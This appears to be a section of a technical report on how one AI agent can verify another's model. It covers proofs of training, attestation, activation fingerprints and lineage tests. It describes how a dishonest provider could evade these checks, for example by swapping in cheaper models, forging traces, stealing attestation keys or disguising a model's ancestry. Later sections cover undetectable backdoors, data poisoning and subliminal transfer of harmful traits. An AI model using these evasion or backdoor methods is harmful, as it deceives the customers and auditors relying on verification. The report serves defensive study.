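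VeriLoRA's developers report that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times as long for a 7-billion-weight model, but these ratios look too high. The largest implies that a training step without a proof takes 23 milliseconds, while an A100 at its rated speed would need about 90 milliseconds for the forward pass alone. Their baseline probably covered only part of the model, but their proving times agree fairly well with those VeriLoRA's developers report.

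If each training step takes a thousandth of the time VeriLoRA needs to prove it, A could train for 10,000 steps in 20 to 42 minutes, but proving them would take 14 to 29 days on one GPU. A could divide the proving among 30 GPUs and finish within a day, but it would still pay for 340 to 690 hours of GPU time. Proving the 3,000 steps of A's actual run would take 4 to 9 days on one GPU, or longer if a batch of 20 invoices contains more text than a step in these tests. By comparison, hiring two providers to train the adapter with reproducible software costs about 4.5 times as much as a single ordinary run.

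B would also need more than four and a half days to check 10,000 separate proofs, at 40 seconds per step. B could repeat the training in far less time, so with this software the proofs are useful only if A can't show anyone its invoices.

B has less to check if A *folds* the proofs together. A combines the proofs in pairs, each time making a new proof that both are valid, until one is left. Akgül and colleagues report that four GPUs folded 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes. A laptop could check the final proof, of about 4 MB, in under 0.2 seconds. At their proving times, proving 10,000 steps would take only 2 to 4 days. But without knowing the model's size, we can't tell how much of the advantage over VeriLoRA comes from a better method.

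### Proving only some of the steps

Xia and colleagues suggest that a trainer could commit to its results as it goes and prove only steps that someone else picks at random afterwards. If B picked 60 of A's 10,000 steps, the proofs would take two to four hours at VeriLoRA's rates. B would be as likely to catch a forgery as with replay.

The commitments would then take the larger share of the time. At the rate Liang and colleagues measured, committing to A's adapter and the optimiser's extra numbers would take about three seconds per step, or roughly nine hours for the whole run. Xia and colleagues list the overhead of these commitments as an open problem.

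### Committing before the test

Liang and colleagues leave training out of the proof and certify only a test score. For A's adapter, zkLLMPoT would work like this:

1. B decides how to calculate the score and which scores are acceptable.
2. A commits to the weights.
3. B chooses the test and sends it to A.
4. A runs the test and sends B the score, with commitments to the intermediate values.
5. A proves, from the score back to the test, that the committed weights produce this score.
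6. B checks the proof and whether the score is acceptable.

The order prevents A from training on the test. If A had seen the 500 invoices before committing, it could have prepared an adapter that did well on those invoices and on little else. The protection works only once per test, because A has seen the invoices by the end and could train its next version on them. It also depends on B, or whoever chooses the test, keeping the invoices from A until the third step.

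If B then buys the adapter, it can recompute the commitment from the file it receives to confirm that this is the adapter A tested. A must also give B the random numbers used in the commitment.

An earlier system, ZkAudit, combined such audits with a proof of training. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for a proof of any calculation on the committed data and weights. But Liang and colleagues report that ZkAudit takes 328 seconds per training step for a model with 3.5 million weights. zkLLMPoT can handle much larger models because the length of the training doesn't affect its proof.

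Liang and colleagues calculated its published times, 41–59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion, by timing the main operations separately and adding up the results. They ran the operations on artificial numbers with the dimensions of real models, and estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. They didn't time a complete proof, which could take longer.

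The times also exclude committing to the weights, which took 138–206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported 124–142 seconds per billion weights, committing to a 13-billion-weight model would take about half an hour. A's 7-billion-weight base model would take about 15 minutes, and its much smaller adapter about a second. A would need to commit to each model only once, so it could reuse the base model's commitment for every later adapter.

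A realistic test also needs more than one sequence of 512 tokens. For a 7-billion-weight model, proving each sequence would presumably take between 59 and 131 seconds. If each of B's 500 invoices fits into one sequence and A proves them one at a time, the test would take 8 to 18 hours. That is slow, but it could be acceptable for an adapter that B might use for years.

The default score is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which isn't the same as accuracy on invoices. The design allows other scores, though. For example, A could give the model each invoice followed by the correct answer, and prove the number of invoices for which the model ranks every token of the answer as the most likely next token.

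zkLLMPoT proves nothing about training, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". If A had copied its adapter from a competitor, or trained it on stolen invoices, it could still produce the same proof of the score. Liang and colleagues compare zkLLMPoT's speed with Kaizen's, but Kaizen proves the training steps themselves, which is much harder.

A score on one test may also poorly predict the score on another. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised its error on the original kind of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A valid proof of the improvement would not reveal the deterioration to B.

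### What a perfect proof leaves out

If proofs took no computation and A could prove every step of its training, B would know that the adapter came from the committed invoices. As with an exact replay, B still would not know whether someone had poisoned those invoices.

Akgül and colleagues use the proof to check rules about the data, such as a limit of 5% on medical documents. The proof shows that A kept to the limit according to the labels in the committed dataset. A commits to the labels along with the documents, so if it labelled a medical invoice as a general one, the proof would still be valid. Someone has to look at the documents, or a sample of them, to find the error.

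B also has to know exactly what the proof shows. Xia and colleagues describe an attack by Gong, Liu and Li in which a provider keeps a large model's architecture and number of weights, but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The provider can still prove that an output came from the committed weights, so a customer who paid for a large model could receive a valid proof but only get the computation of a small one.

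The software can also prove less than its users think. While testing changes to the public zkLLM code, Xia and colleagues found that this version didn't tie the proof to the values of the weights, so the proof still passed after they altered the weights. The sumcheck mathematics was sound, but the program omitted the link that B would care about most.

Even if the program is correct, the proof covers only the runs that A submits, so A can leave out failed runs as easily as with a signed record.

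## How can an agent show which weights it is running?

A may not want to hand over its adapter. It could instead offer a service where B sends an invoice and A returns the total and the date. B then has no file to hash or test, and A could switch to a cheaper model than the one it signed. A cryptographic proof for each answer would rule this out, but each proof could take minutes.

The model can also change by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug that, for weeks, stopped Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens. It also cites tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time.

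### Do providers substitute models?

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 through undocumented routes, often in countries where the makers don't sell access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They then bought access to eight models from each of three services and used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program, to compare the answers with those of known models.

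In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers looked like they came from a different model than the one being sold. For example, the answers from two services' "GPT-5" looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In three more cases, the program identified the right model, but the answers were unusually far from the official ones.

When Zhang and colleagues tried LLMmap on models they ran themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. That error rate would explain about one of the 11 matches, but the trial covered only three kinds of substitution. Four of the 11 matches were to a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match supports a claim of substitution but doesn't prove it.

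The 46% also isn't an estimate for ordinary providers, because the operators of 15 of the 17 services didn't disclose who they were. But B may know just as little about A.

Accuracy tests might not reveal a substitution to B. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 42.9% on a set of science questions where the real GPT-4o-mini scores 44.6%. The gap is wider on a harder mathematics test, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scores 14.4%. Conversely, "Gemini-2.5-flash" passed the fingerprint check at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% when served by Google. Either something other than the model was wrong, or the fingerprint missed a substitution.

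A could make detection harder by using the cheaper model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this that uses only the returned text. Honest providers choose different sampling settings and hidden instructions, which shift all their answers, so the test has to tolerate these shifts but still detect a few answers from another model. It is even harder to detect that the same model has been stored with fewer bits. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a text-only test perfectly distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit versions of one model, but scored only 0.67 on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of another, where guessing would score 0.5. The versions came from different providers, so other differences between the providers may have helped.

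### Hardware attestation step by step

B would learn more if A's computer could report what it is running. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip. The chip encrypts the area's memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or change it. *Hardware attestation* is a signed statement from the chip about the software running there. On current AI servers, this usually involves a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU in a matching mode. B would check A's service like this:

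1. A starts its software in the protected area. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and the resulting value is the *measurement*.
2. B sends A a random number that it has never used before, called a *challenge*. This stops A from replaying an old report from before it changed the software.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the challenge and a public key that the software has just created. The GPU signs a report of its own.
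4. B checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and confirms that the makers haven't revoked them.
5. B compares the measurement with the value it expects for the software A claims to run.
6. If everything matches, B encrypts a session key with the public key from the report and sends it to A. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt the session key, which then protects the invoices and answers.

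The public key matters because A might own two machines. Without it, A could forward B's challenge to a machine with the right software, return that machine's report, and use a cheaper model on the other machine to process the invoices.

The measurement covers the software present at launch, which may load many gigabytes of weights afterwards. The software therefore has to hash the weights and refuse any file other than the one A signed. B has to know that the software does this, because the chip doesn't check it.

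### How much attestation slows a model down

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) ran the same models on the same machine with confidential-computing protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a stake in the subject, but they report bad results as well as good ones. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured the older H100 GPU.

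| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, answering | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | One H100, answering, two models | 17.7% and 21.1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, answering, standard software | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, answering, adjusted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, answering, adjusted software | About 1.5% or 3% |
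| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10–13% |

Protection doesn't slow the GPU's calculations, but it does slow communication with the GPU. Sending one instruction took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test program that imitated one step of text generation, protection made the step take 2.4 times as long when the program sent 181 instructions separately, but only 4% longer when it sent them all as one prepared package.

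*EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on the H200 GPU was large for short inputs and small batches and shrank as these grew. If A handles a few invoices at a time, it should expect a loss nearer the top of the range. Even a 39% loss is very small compared with the slowdown from producing a cryptographic proof. Going by the training figure, A could also train its adapter in a protected environment and get evidence about the process for about a tenth more computing time.

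### Proposals for agents

Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence (TRACE) is a specification for attested records of what an agent ran and did. A TRACE record links the hardware environment to the software, the policies in force, the types of data and the tools the agent used. The specification combines existing internet standards for attestation with SCITT logging. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). In August 2026 the Linux Foundation announced that it would govern TRACE.

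Attestation alone can't prove everything an agent did. The chip signs a statement about which software started, and that software then records the agent's actions. If the agent sends data by a route the software doesn't monitor, the record will be genuine but incomplete. OPAQUE's chief executive says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did," but the second claim requires more than attestation. OPAQUE's reference library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, though it may have far fewer users because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

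A Weight Custody Manifest covers a different case, where B runs A's model on B's own computers but A doesn't want B to copy the weights. Imran Siddique describes the format, an open specification that hasn't reached version 1.0, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A encrypts the weights, and the manifest identifies them and lists the measurements of the serving software that is allowed to use them. The model's builder and a custodian sign the manifest.

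When B's machine starts, the custodian's key service sends it a challenge, checks its attestation report against the manifest, and releases the decryption key only to approved software. The software must renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving and erase the key. The manifest can also link to an OpenSSF model signature, so B could confirm that the approved weights are the ones A published.

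In Siddique's demonstration, the service released a key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The attestation reports were synthetic and the key was a placeholder, so this tested the decision rule but not the hardware protection. The software also passed 91 conformance tests, but these were the project's own. Siddique warns that an approved measurement doesn't make software safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, B can use it.

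### Whom B has to trust

With attestation, B must trust other parties instead of A, starting with the chip makers, because anyone who controls their signing keys can produce a valid report about any software. On the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, B would depend on both Intel and NVIDIA.

B also depends on the measured code. A measurement is only a hash, so B needs the source code and a way to rebuild the same program from it, or an auditor who has done this. A flaw in the code can let an attacker take control after launch without changing the launch measurement.

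Physical access is a problem because A may own the machine. Asad and Grunseid say the hardware keeps out people with physical access, but they tested only its speed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors. It required physical access, control of the machine's system software and less than $1,000 of equipment. The researchers extracted keys that sign attestation reports and showed that this also undermined attestation for NVIDIA GPUs. Shortly before, a European team had published Battering RAM, which used a device costing about $50 to attack servers with an older kind of memory. Intel and AMD replied that their security guarantees don't cover such physical attacks.

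With a stolen attestation key, A could sign a report for a machine with no protection, and B's checks would pass. Attestation is therefore weakest when a dishonest owner has physical access to the machine. It is more convincing if A rents the machine from a large cloud company and can't touch it. But then B has to trust the company's staff, and B also needs evidence of where the machine is, because a valid report doesn't show this.

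### Activation fingerprints

Statistical checks don't need special hardware. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, and different weights produce different activations. In TOPLOC, the provider sends a compressed record of the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. A verifier with the same weights runs the model on the prompt and answer, then compares its activations with that record. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, it can process all the tokens at once, often three to five times as fast as generating them.

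The verifier still needs the weights and a large GPU, an objection raised in *TensorCommitments* (2026). If A keeps its weights secret, B would have to rely on an auditor that A has shown them to.

Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models failed to detect small changes such as quantisation. Their version, Activation-DiFR, sends a few random combinations of the activations. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, with a score above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A subtler change, storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, took about four tokens to detect on one model and up to 20 on another.

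A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A could generate an answer with a cheap model, or make one up, then run the right model over it to get a valid fingerprint. Having to run the right model anyway reduces A's incentive to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it removes the incentive, but their own figures suggest that some remains. If processing a finished text is three to five times as fast as generating it, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the right one, A would still save more than half the cost by cheating.

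The other method, Token-DiFR, also checks the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score. In the usual sampling method, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the highest total. If A and B agree on the seed for the noise, B can work out which token A should have picked. Suppose the model scores "1" at 5.0 and "7" at 4.6, and the noise adds 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so A should return "7". If it returns "1", the gap between the totals is 0.3. Rounding differences cause some small gaps, but many gaps or large ones suggest that A did something else.

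Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens, again with a score above 0.999. Smaller changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, because an altered model often picks the same token as the original. Differences between honest set-ups also limit what the test can detect. For one model, the test could no longer reliably detect a small change in sampling temperature when it had to allow for several types of GPU.

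B usually averages the gaps over many tokens, which could hide one altered digit in an account number. If the model gave the original digit a high probability, the gap at the altered digit should be large, so B should check the largest gaps as well as the average.

### Choosing what to check after A has committed

A could also run the right model only when it expects a check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) therefore has the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features before the verifier asks about it. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor poses as an ordinary customer and identifies itself only after receiving the answers. The provider must keep about 1 KB of data per token in case someone asks for it.

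The odds work as they do for replayed training. If A uses a different model for a tenth of requests, and an audit always detects an altered answer, 29 random audits would have a 95% chance of catching A at least once.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check the computation without repeating the whole of it. A has already published a commitment to its weights. After answering, A also commits to the *execution trace*, which is the full list of activations. Each activation *a*ⱼ depends on activations in the layer before it:

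*a*ⱼ = φ(Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function such as ReLU. B randomly picks an activation in the output layer. A reveals it, the activations that feed into it and the relevant weights, and B checks that these values satisfy the formula. B then picks one of those earlier activations and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Checking isolated activations worked badly because differences between models tended to show up only in late layers.

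A's extra work takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. When Anchuri and colleagues compared models that behaved very differently, the test caught the wrong model every time. They also tried several ways of forging a trace, and all failed. But they acknowledge that a malicious provider could change a language model's output in subtler ways that the test would be very unlikely to catch, and they leave this problem open.

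Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give numbers that help explain the difference. They divide the computation of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 chunks. A commits to the values passing between the chunks, then proves the first and last chunks and a random sample of the other 161. The chance that the sample includes a false chunk depends on how many there are:

| False chunks among the 161 | 3 sampled | 20 sampled |
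|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | 12.4% |
| 8 | 14.3% | 66.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

If A runs a different model throughout, its calculations won't match the committed weights in any chunk, so checking almost any sample exposes the substitution. To leave only one false chunk, A has to compute all the others correctly with the right weights, including those that depend on the false value. This saves A almost no computation, so a provider has little reason to do it just to cut costs, but may still do it to produce a particular wrong answer.

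Repeating the audit helps if A repeats the fraud. Lim and Yong calculate that, with three samples per audit, B needs 37 audits to have an even chance of catching one false chunk, and 160 for a 95% chance. But if A falsifies a single invoice, B gets only one chance to catch it.

B also has to choose the sample after A commits. If software derives the sample from A's commitments, A can keep changing them until the sample misses the false chunk. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

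Proving the sampled chunks also takes time. For the 70-billion-weight model, Lim and Yong took 21 minutes to prove five chunks. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Like other such proofs, this one covers a quantised version of the model. For a smaller model, the quantised and original versions chose the same next token only about 85% of the time. A would therefore have to serve the quantised version for the proof to apply to its answers.

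Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection per request can still deter cheating if B sends many requests and penalties are high. This is plausible when A would save a fraction of a cent per invoice by cheating. Deterrence is less reliable when A could redirect one large payment, so B should still check account numbers against its own supplier records before it pays.

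## What can be learned from the weights themselves?

If B has A's file but no record that it trusts, it can still examine the weights without A's help. B can often tell from them which model the file descends from, but it can tell much less about what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried.

B already has the base model for A's adapter, so ancestry matters more when A offers a complete model. Suppose A offers a 7-billion-weight model and claims to have trained it from scratch. If A instead fine-tuned someone else's model, B could inherit that model's flaws and break its licence. B can't rely on publishers' own labels to check the claim. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face doesn't require publishers to name a parent model or check the ones they name, and they cite a finding that over 60% of models there document no parent.

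### Why a model resembles its parent

Training usually begins with random weights. A vast number of weight settings work about equally well for a given task, and the starting point strongly influences which one training reaches. Two developers who use the same architecture and data but different random numbers therefore end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually changes them only slightly.

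One way to compare two lists of weights is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and near 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir got 0.998 when they compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with the original, and 0.003 when they compared it with an unrelated model of the same shape.

Less extreme results must be compared with a baseline. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the attention weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Unrelated models score roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is high, but less striking than it would be if they scored zero.

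### From resemblance to a p-value

A *p-value* is the probability of finding a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the models are unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate it exactly. The method relies on the arbitrary order of the thousands of hidden units in each layer of a language model. If a developer swaps two units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the model's answers stay the same.

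A layer might have only four units, which detect dates, totals, names and addresses. An independently trained model might learn the same four detectors, but in any of 24 orders, so the chance that all four are in the same positions is 1 in 24, or about 4%. A fine-tuned copy would almost certainly keep them in their original positions.

To test whether models X and Y are related, B could do the following:

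1. Measure how similar the weights of X and Y are.
2. Make 99 copies of X, each with its hidden units in a random order.
3. Measure how similar each copy is to Y.
4. Count how many copies are at least as similar to Y as the original X is.

If none of the 99 reorderings of X's hidden units scores as high as the original order, the p-value is 1/100. If the models are unrelated, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to score highest, so the original has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This holds whatever data the developers used, as long as X's training method treated all hidden units alike, as the usual methods do.

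A faster version pairs each unit in X with a similar unit in Y and checks whether paired units have the same position in both models. Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of models from a set of 21 with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the models was Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through another 750 billion tokens of training, over a third of the number Llama 2 was originally trained on.

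B can choose the false-positive rate. If it accuses A only when the p-value is below 0.01, it will wrongly flag 1% of unrelated models. Similar training doesn't seem to cause extra false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with different random numbers and applied four tests at four points during training. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which isn't unusual for 16 tries.

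A can defeat the exact test by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. The model will give the same answers, but its units will no longer line up with its parent's. Zhu and colleagues built a second test to handle this. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that come from separate matrices, so anyone who reorders one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way. The test matches the two models' units using each matrix separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. It again found all 69 related pairs, and it still worked after Zhu and colleagues retrained individual layers from scratch. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results behaved like p-values, but there is no proof that they always will.

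### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, Cisco released a free tool that makes such comparisons easier. It first compares the models' metadata, such as the number and size of their layers, and classifies some pairs as related on that basis alone. This is quick but risky if B relies on it too much. The 21 models that Zhu and colleagues tested all had the same architecture, yet two thirds of the pairs were unrelated. The tool doesn't treat every shared design as proof of ancestry, however. In Cisco's own benchmark, it correctly classified Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of the Llama design, as unrelated.

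When the metadata is ambiguous, the kit compares five features of the weights:

- the geometric relationships between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens
- the sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how often words appeared in training
- the small normalisation layers, which change little during fine-tuning
- the way the size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- the weights themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers

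The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 as the dividing line. Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs and reported four errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%, which implies three missed relationships and one false alarm. Cisco attributes all four to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4 or rebuilding its vocabulary. Such changes could explain the missed relationships, but not the false alarm.

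One false alarm in 56 is a rate of 1.8%. The kit can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models, and at that rate a model unrelated to all of them would produce two or three false matches. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single error and Cisco chose difficult pairs, but B should still treat a match from a database search as a reason to look further.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads only 100–300 MB of a 7-billion-weight model's 15 GB. It found the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the actual false-positive rate could still be almost 3%. The tool gives no verdict when the evidence is weak, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relationship.

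Because reordering or rotating the weights defeats most of its comparisons, it also compares the matrices' *singular values*. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, and they stay the same under such changes. If the singular values match but the weights don't, B has reason to suspect a disguise. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a newer fingerprint, based on how a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer, that survives reordering, merging and deliberate evasion. This is promising, but Bin Adil and Aamir cite attacks that defeated earlier fingerprints thought to be robust.

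### When B can only see the answers

If A offers a service instead of a file, B can compare the service's answers with those of a suspected parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave models random prompts and counted how often the models chose the same next token. They also compared the suspect with other models to see how much agreement to expect by chance.

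Suppose A's model agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the next most similar model on 480. Sampling error alone would almost never produce a gap of 140, so B has good evidence that A's model is unusually close to the suspected parent. The method was tested on two collections with over 600 models in total, all with at most 4 billion weights. It found 80–90% of the parent–child relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real.

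But two models can be unusually close without one descending from the other. Two independently developed medical models, for example, may agree often because their makers used similar data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that models with similar training data can behave more alike than a parent model and one derived from it.

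Their own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. Models predict examples from late in training better than early ones, and developers usually shuffle their data. If a suspect model also predicts a developer's later examples better than the earlier ones, it probably descends from that developer's model, because an unrelated model's predictions should not follow that random order. In over 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion weights, the p-value was about one in 100 million or lower for all but six.

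The tester needs the training data in its original order, which few developers publish. A dishonest developer could fake the order by sorting its examples according to how well the suspect model predicts them. A hash of the ordered data would rule this out if it was entered in a public log before the suspect model appeared.

| Test | What the tester needs | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
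| Zhu and colleagues, exact | Both models' weights, same architecture | All 69 related pairs found; tester sets the false-positive rate | Reordered hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, robust | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found | No guaranteed false-positive rate |
| Cisco | Both models' weights and metadata | 4 errors in 111 pairs | Large changes in size or vocabulary |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | 13 of 13 parents found; no false alarms in 107 | Rotated weights, changed number of layers |
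| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | 80–90% of relationships found; 5–10% of positive verdicts wrong | Heavy retraining, deliberate disguise |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers and the ordered training data | Strong evidence in all but six of over 40 cases | Few people have the data |

The tests that use only answers also assume that A doesn't know which prompts B will send. *Stemma* (2026) states this assumption for its own test, and Nikolić and colleagues leave the case of providers who adapt to the tester to later work.

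*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, gets around every test that compares weights. The new model can start from its own random numbers, so nothing links its weights to the other model's. Zhu and colleagues define such models as independent. This definition makes sense for a dispute about copied files, but it leaves out an important route by which a flaw can pass between models, which matters if B wants to know where a flaw came from.

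### Backdoors that a true record doesn't reveal

Suppose that A's record is complete and accurate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that A's model could still contain a backdoor that nobody else can find. Their two main results rest on different assumptions.

An attacker can add a backdoor to any *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, changes the model's answer. The signature can be hidden in tiny changes to the input. Someone without the secret key can't forge a signature, so they will practically never trigger the backdoor, however many inputs they test. But they might notice the extra component if they could examine the model's internals.

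The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but applies only to certain simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses numbers with a secret pattern. Telling them apart from random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The attacker needs to control only these numbers and can use exactly the data and training program that the customer prescribed.

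Even an exact replay therefore wouldn't expose the backdoor if B used A's random numbers, so B should have them generated from a seed that A didn't choose. The proof doesn't show that A can plant such a backdoor in a language model with an ordinary LoRA adapter. It does show that no scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold.

In 2025, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a user can sometimes neutralise backdoors without detecting them, provided the task has a simple mathematical structure. The task of reading invoices probably lacks such a structure.

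### A few hundred documents

Someone who never handles the model can also plant a backdoor by poisoning its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded meaningless text. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase when the data included 250 of these documents, but the attack wasn't reliable with 100.

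The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't dilute the poisoned data enough to protect the model. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be unrealistic for a large model.

How easily B could find 250 poisoned documents depends on where they are. Among A's 20,000 invoices, they would make up 1.25%, and a random sample of 240 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. B would still have to recognise it as poisoned. If the documents were among 100 million used to train the base model, B would need to read about 1.2 million to have the same chance of encountering one.

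Gibberish is easy to teach and to notice, so the experiments don't show that 250 documents would be enough to make a model alter account numbers. A supplier who can only add documents to A's data has much less control than the attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof, so the poisoning may leave traces in the model that a scanner can find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

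### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Even reading all 20,000 documents may not be enough for B, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After filtering out anything other than numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

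Students also picked up more worrying traits. When other training had made the teacher generally harmful, students trained on its filtered numbers gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. If the two start from the same weights and the teacher has moved a small distance from them, a small training step on the teacher's answers can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the answers are about. The lists of numbers presumably contain slight statistical patterns that produce the effect only in a model with nearly the same weights.

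Agents that exchange adapters for one popular base model meet this condition. Suppose A used another agent's fine-tuned version of that model to write or label its 20,000 training invoices. Each invoice could be correct, and an accurate list of their hashes would look normal. B would have a reason for concern only if A had recorded which model produced the data. An ancestry test wouldn't identify that model, because it would link A's model only to the shared base.

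The traits passed on in these experiments were broad tendencies, which B could look for with ordinary questions. The experiments don't show that a rule tied to one rare phrase would pass through unrelated data the same way.

### What scanners can find

Backdoor scanners have improved. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes one that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, tests pieces of them as possible triggers, and looks for unusual patterns in the model's attention and outputs. It recovered working triggers from a range of models.

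Microsoft's scanner needs the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same output. An adapter that inserts one fixed account number might therefore be easier to catch than one that changes a single digit. Microsoft doesn't present a clean result as proof that a model is safe. The IC3 survey concluded in August 2026 that no generally effective way to find backdoors exists, and that still seems right.

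B has an advantage with an adapter, because it can compare the model with and without the adapter. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) had agents do this. The researchers trained adapters for a text-based household game on recordings of expert play, and added an odd habit to each. One adapter made the model check its inventory just before the winning move, and the other made it look around after first picking something up. An agent based on a Claude model could run games with both the base model and the adapted one, see where their actions first differed, and describe what the adapter did.

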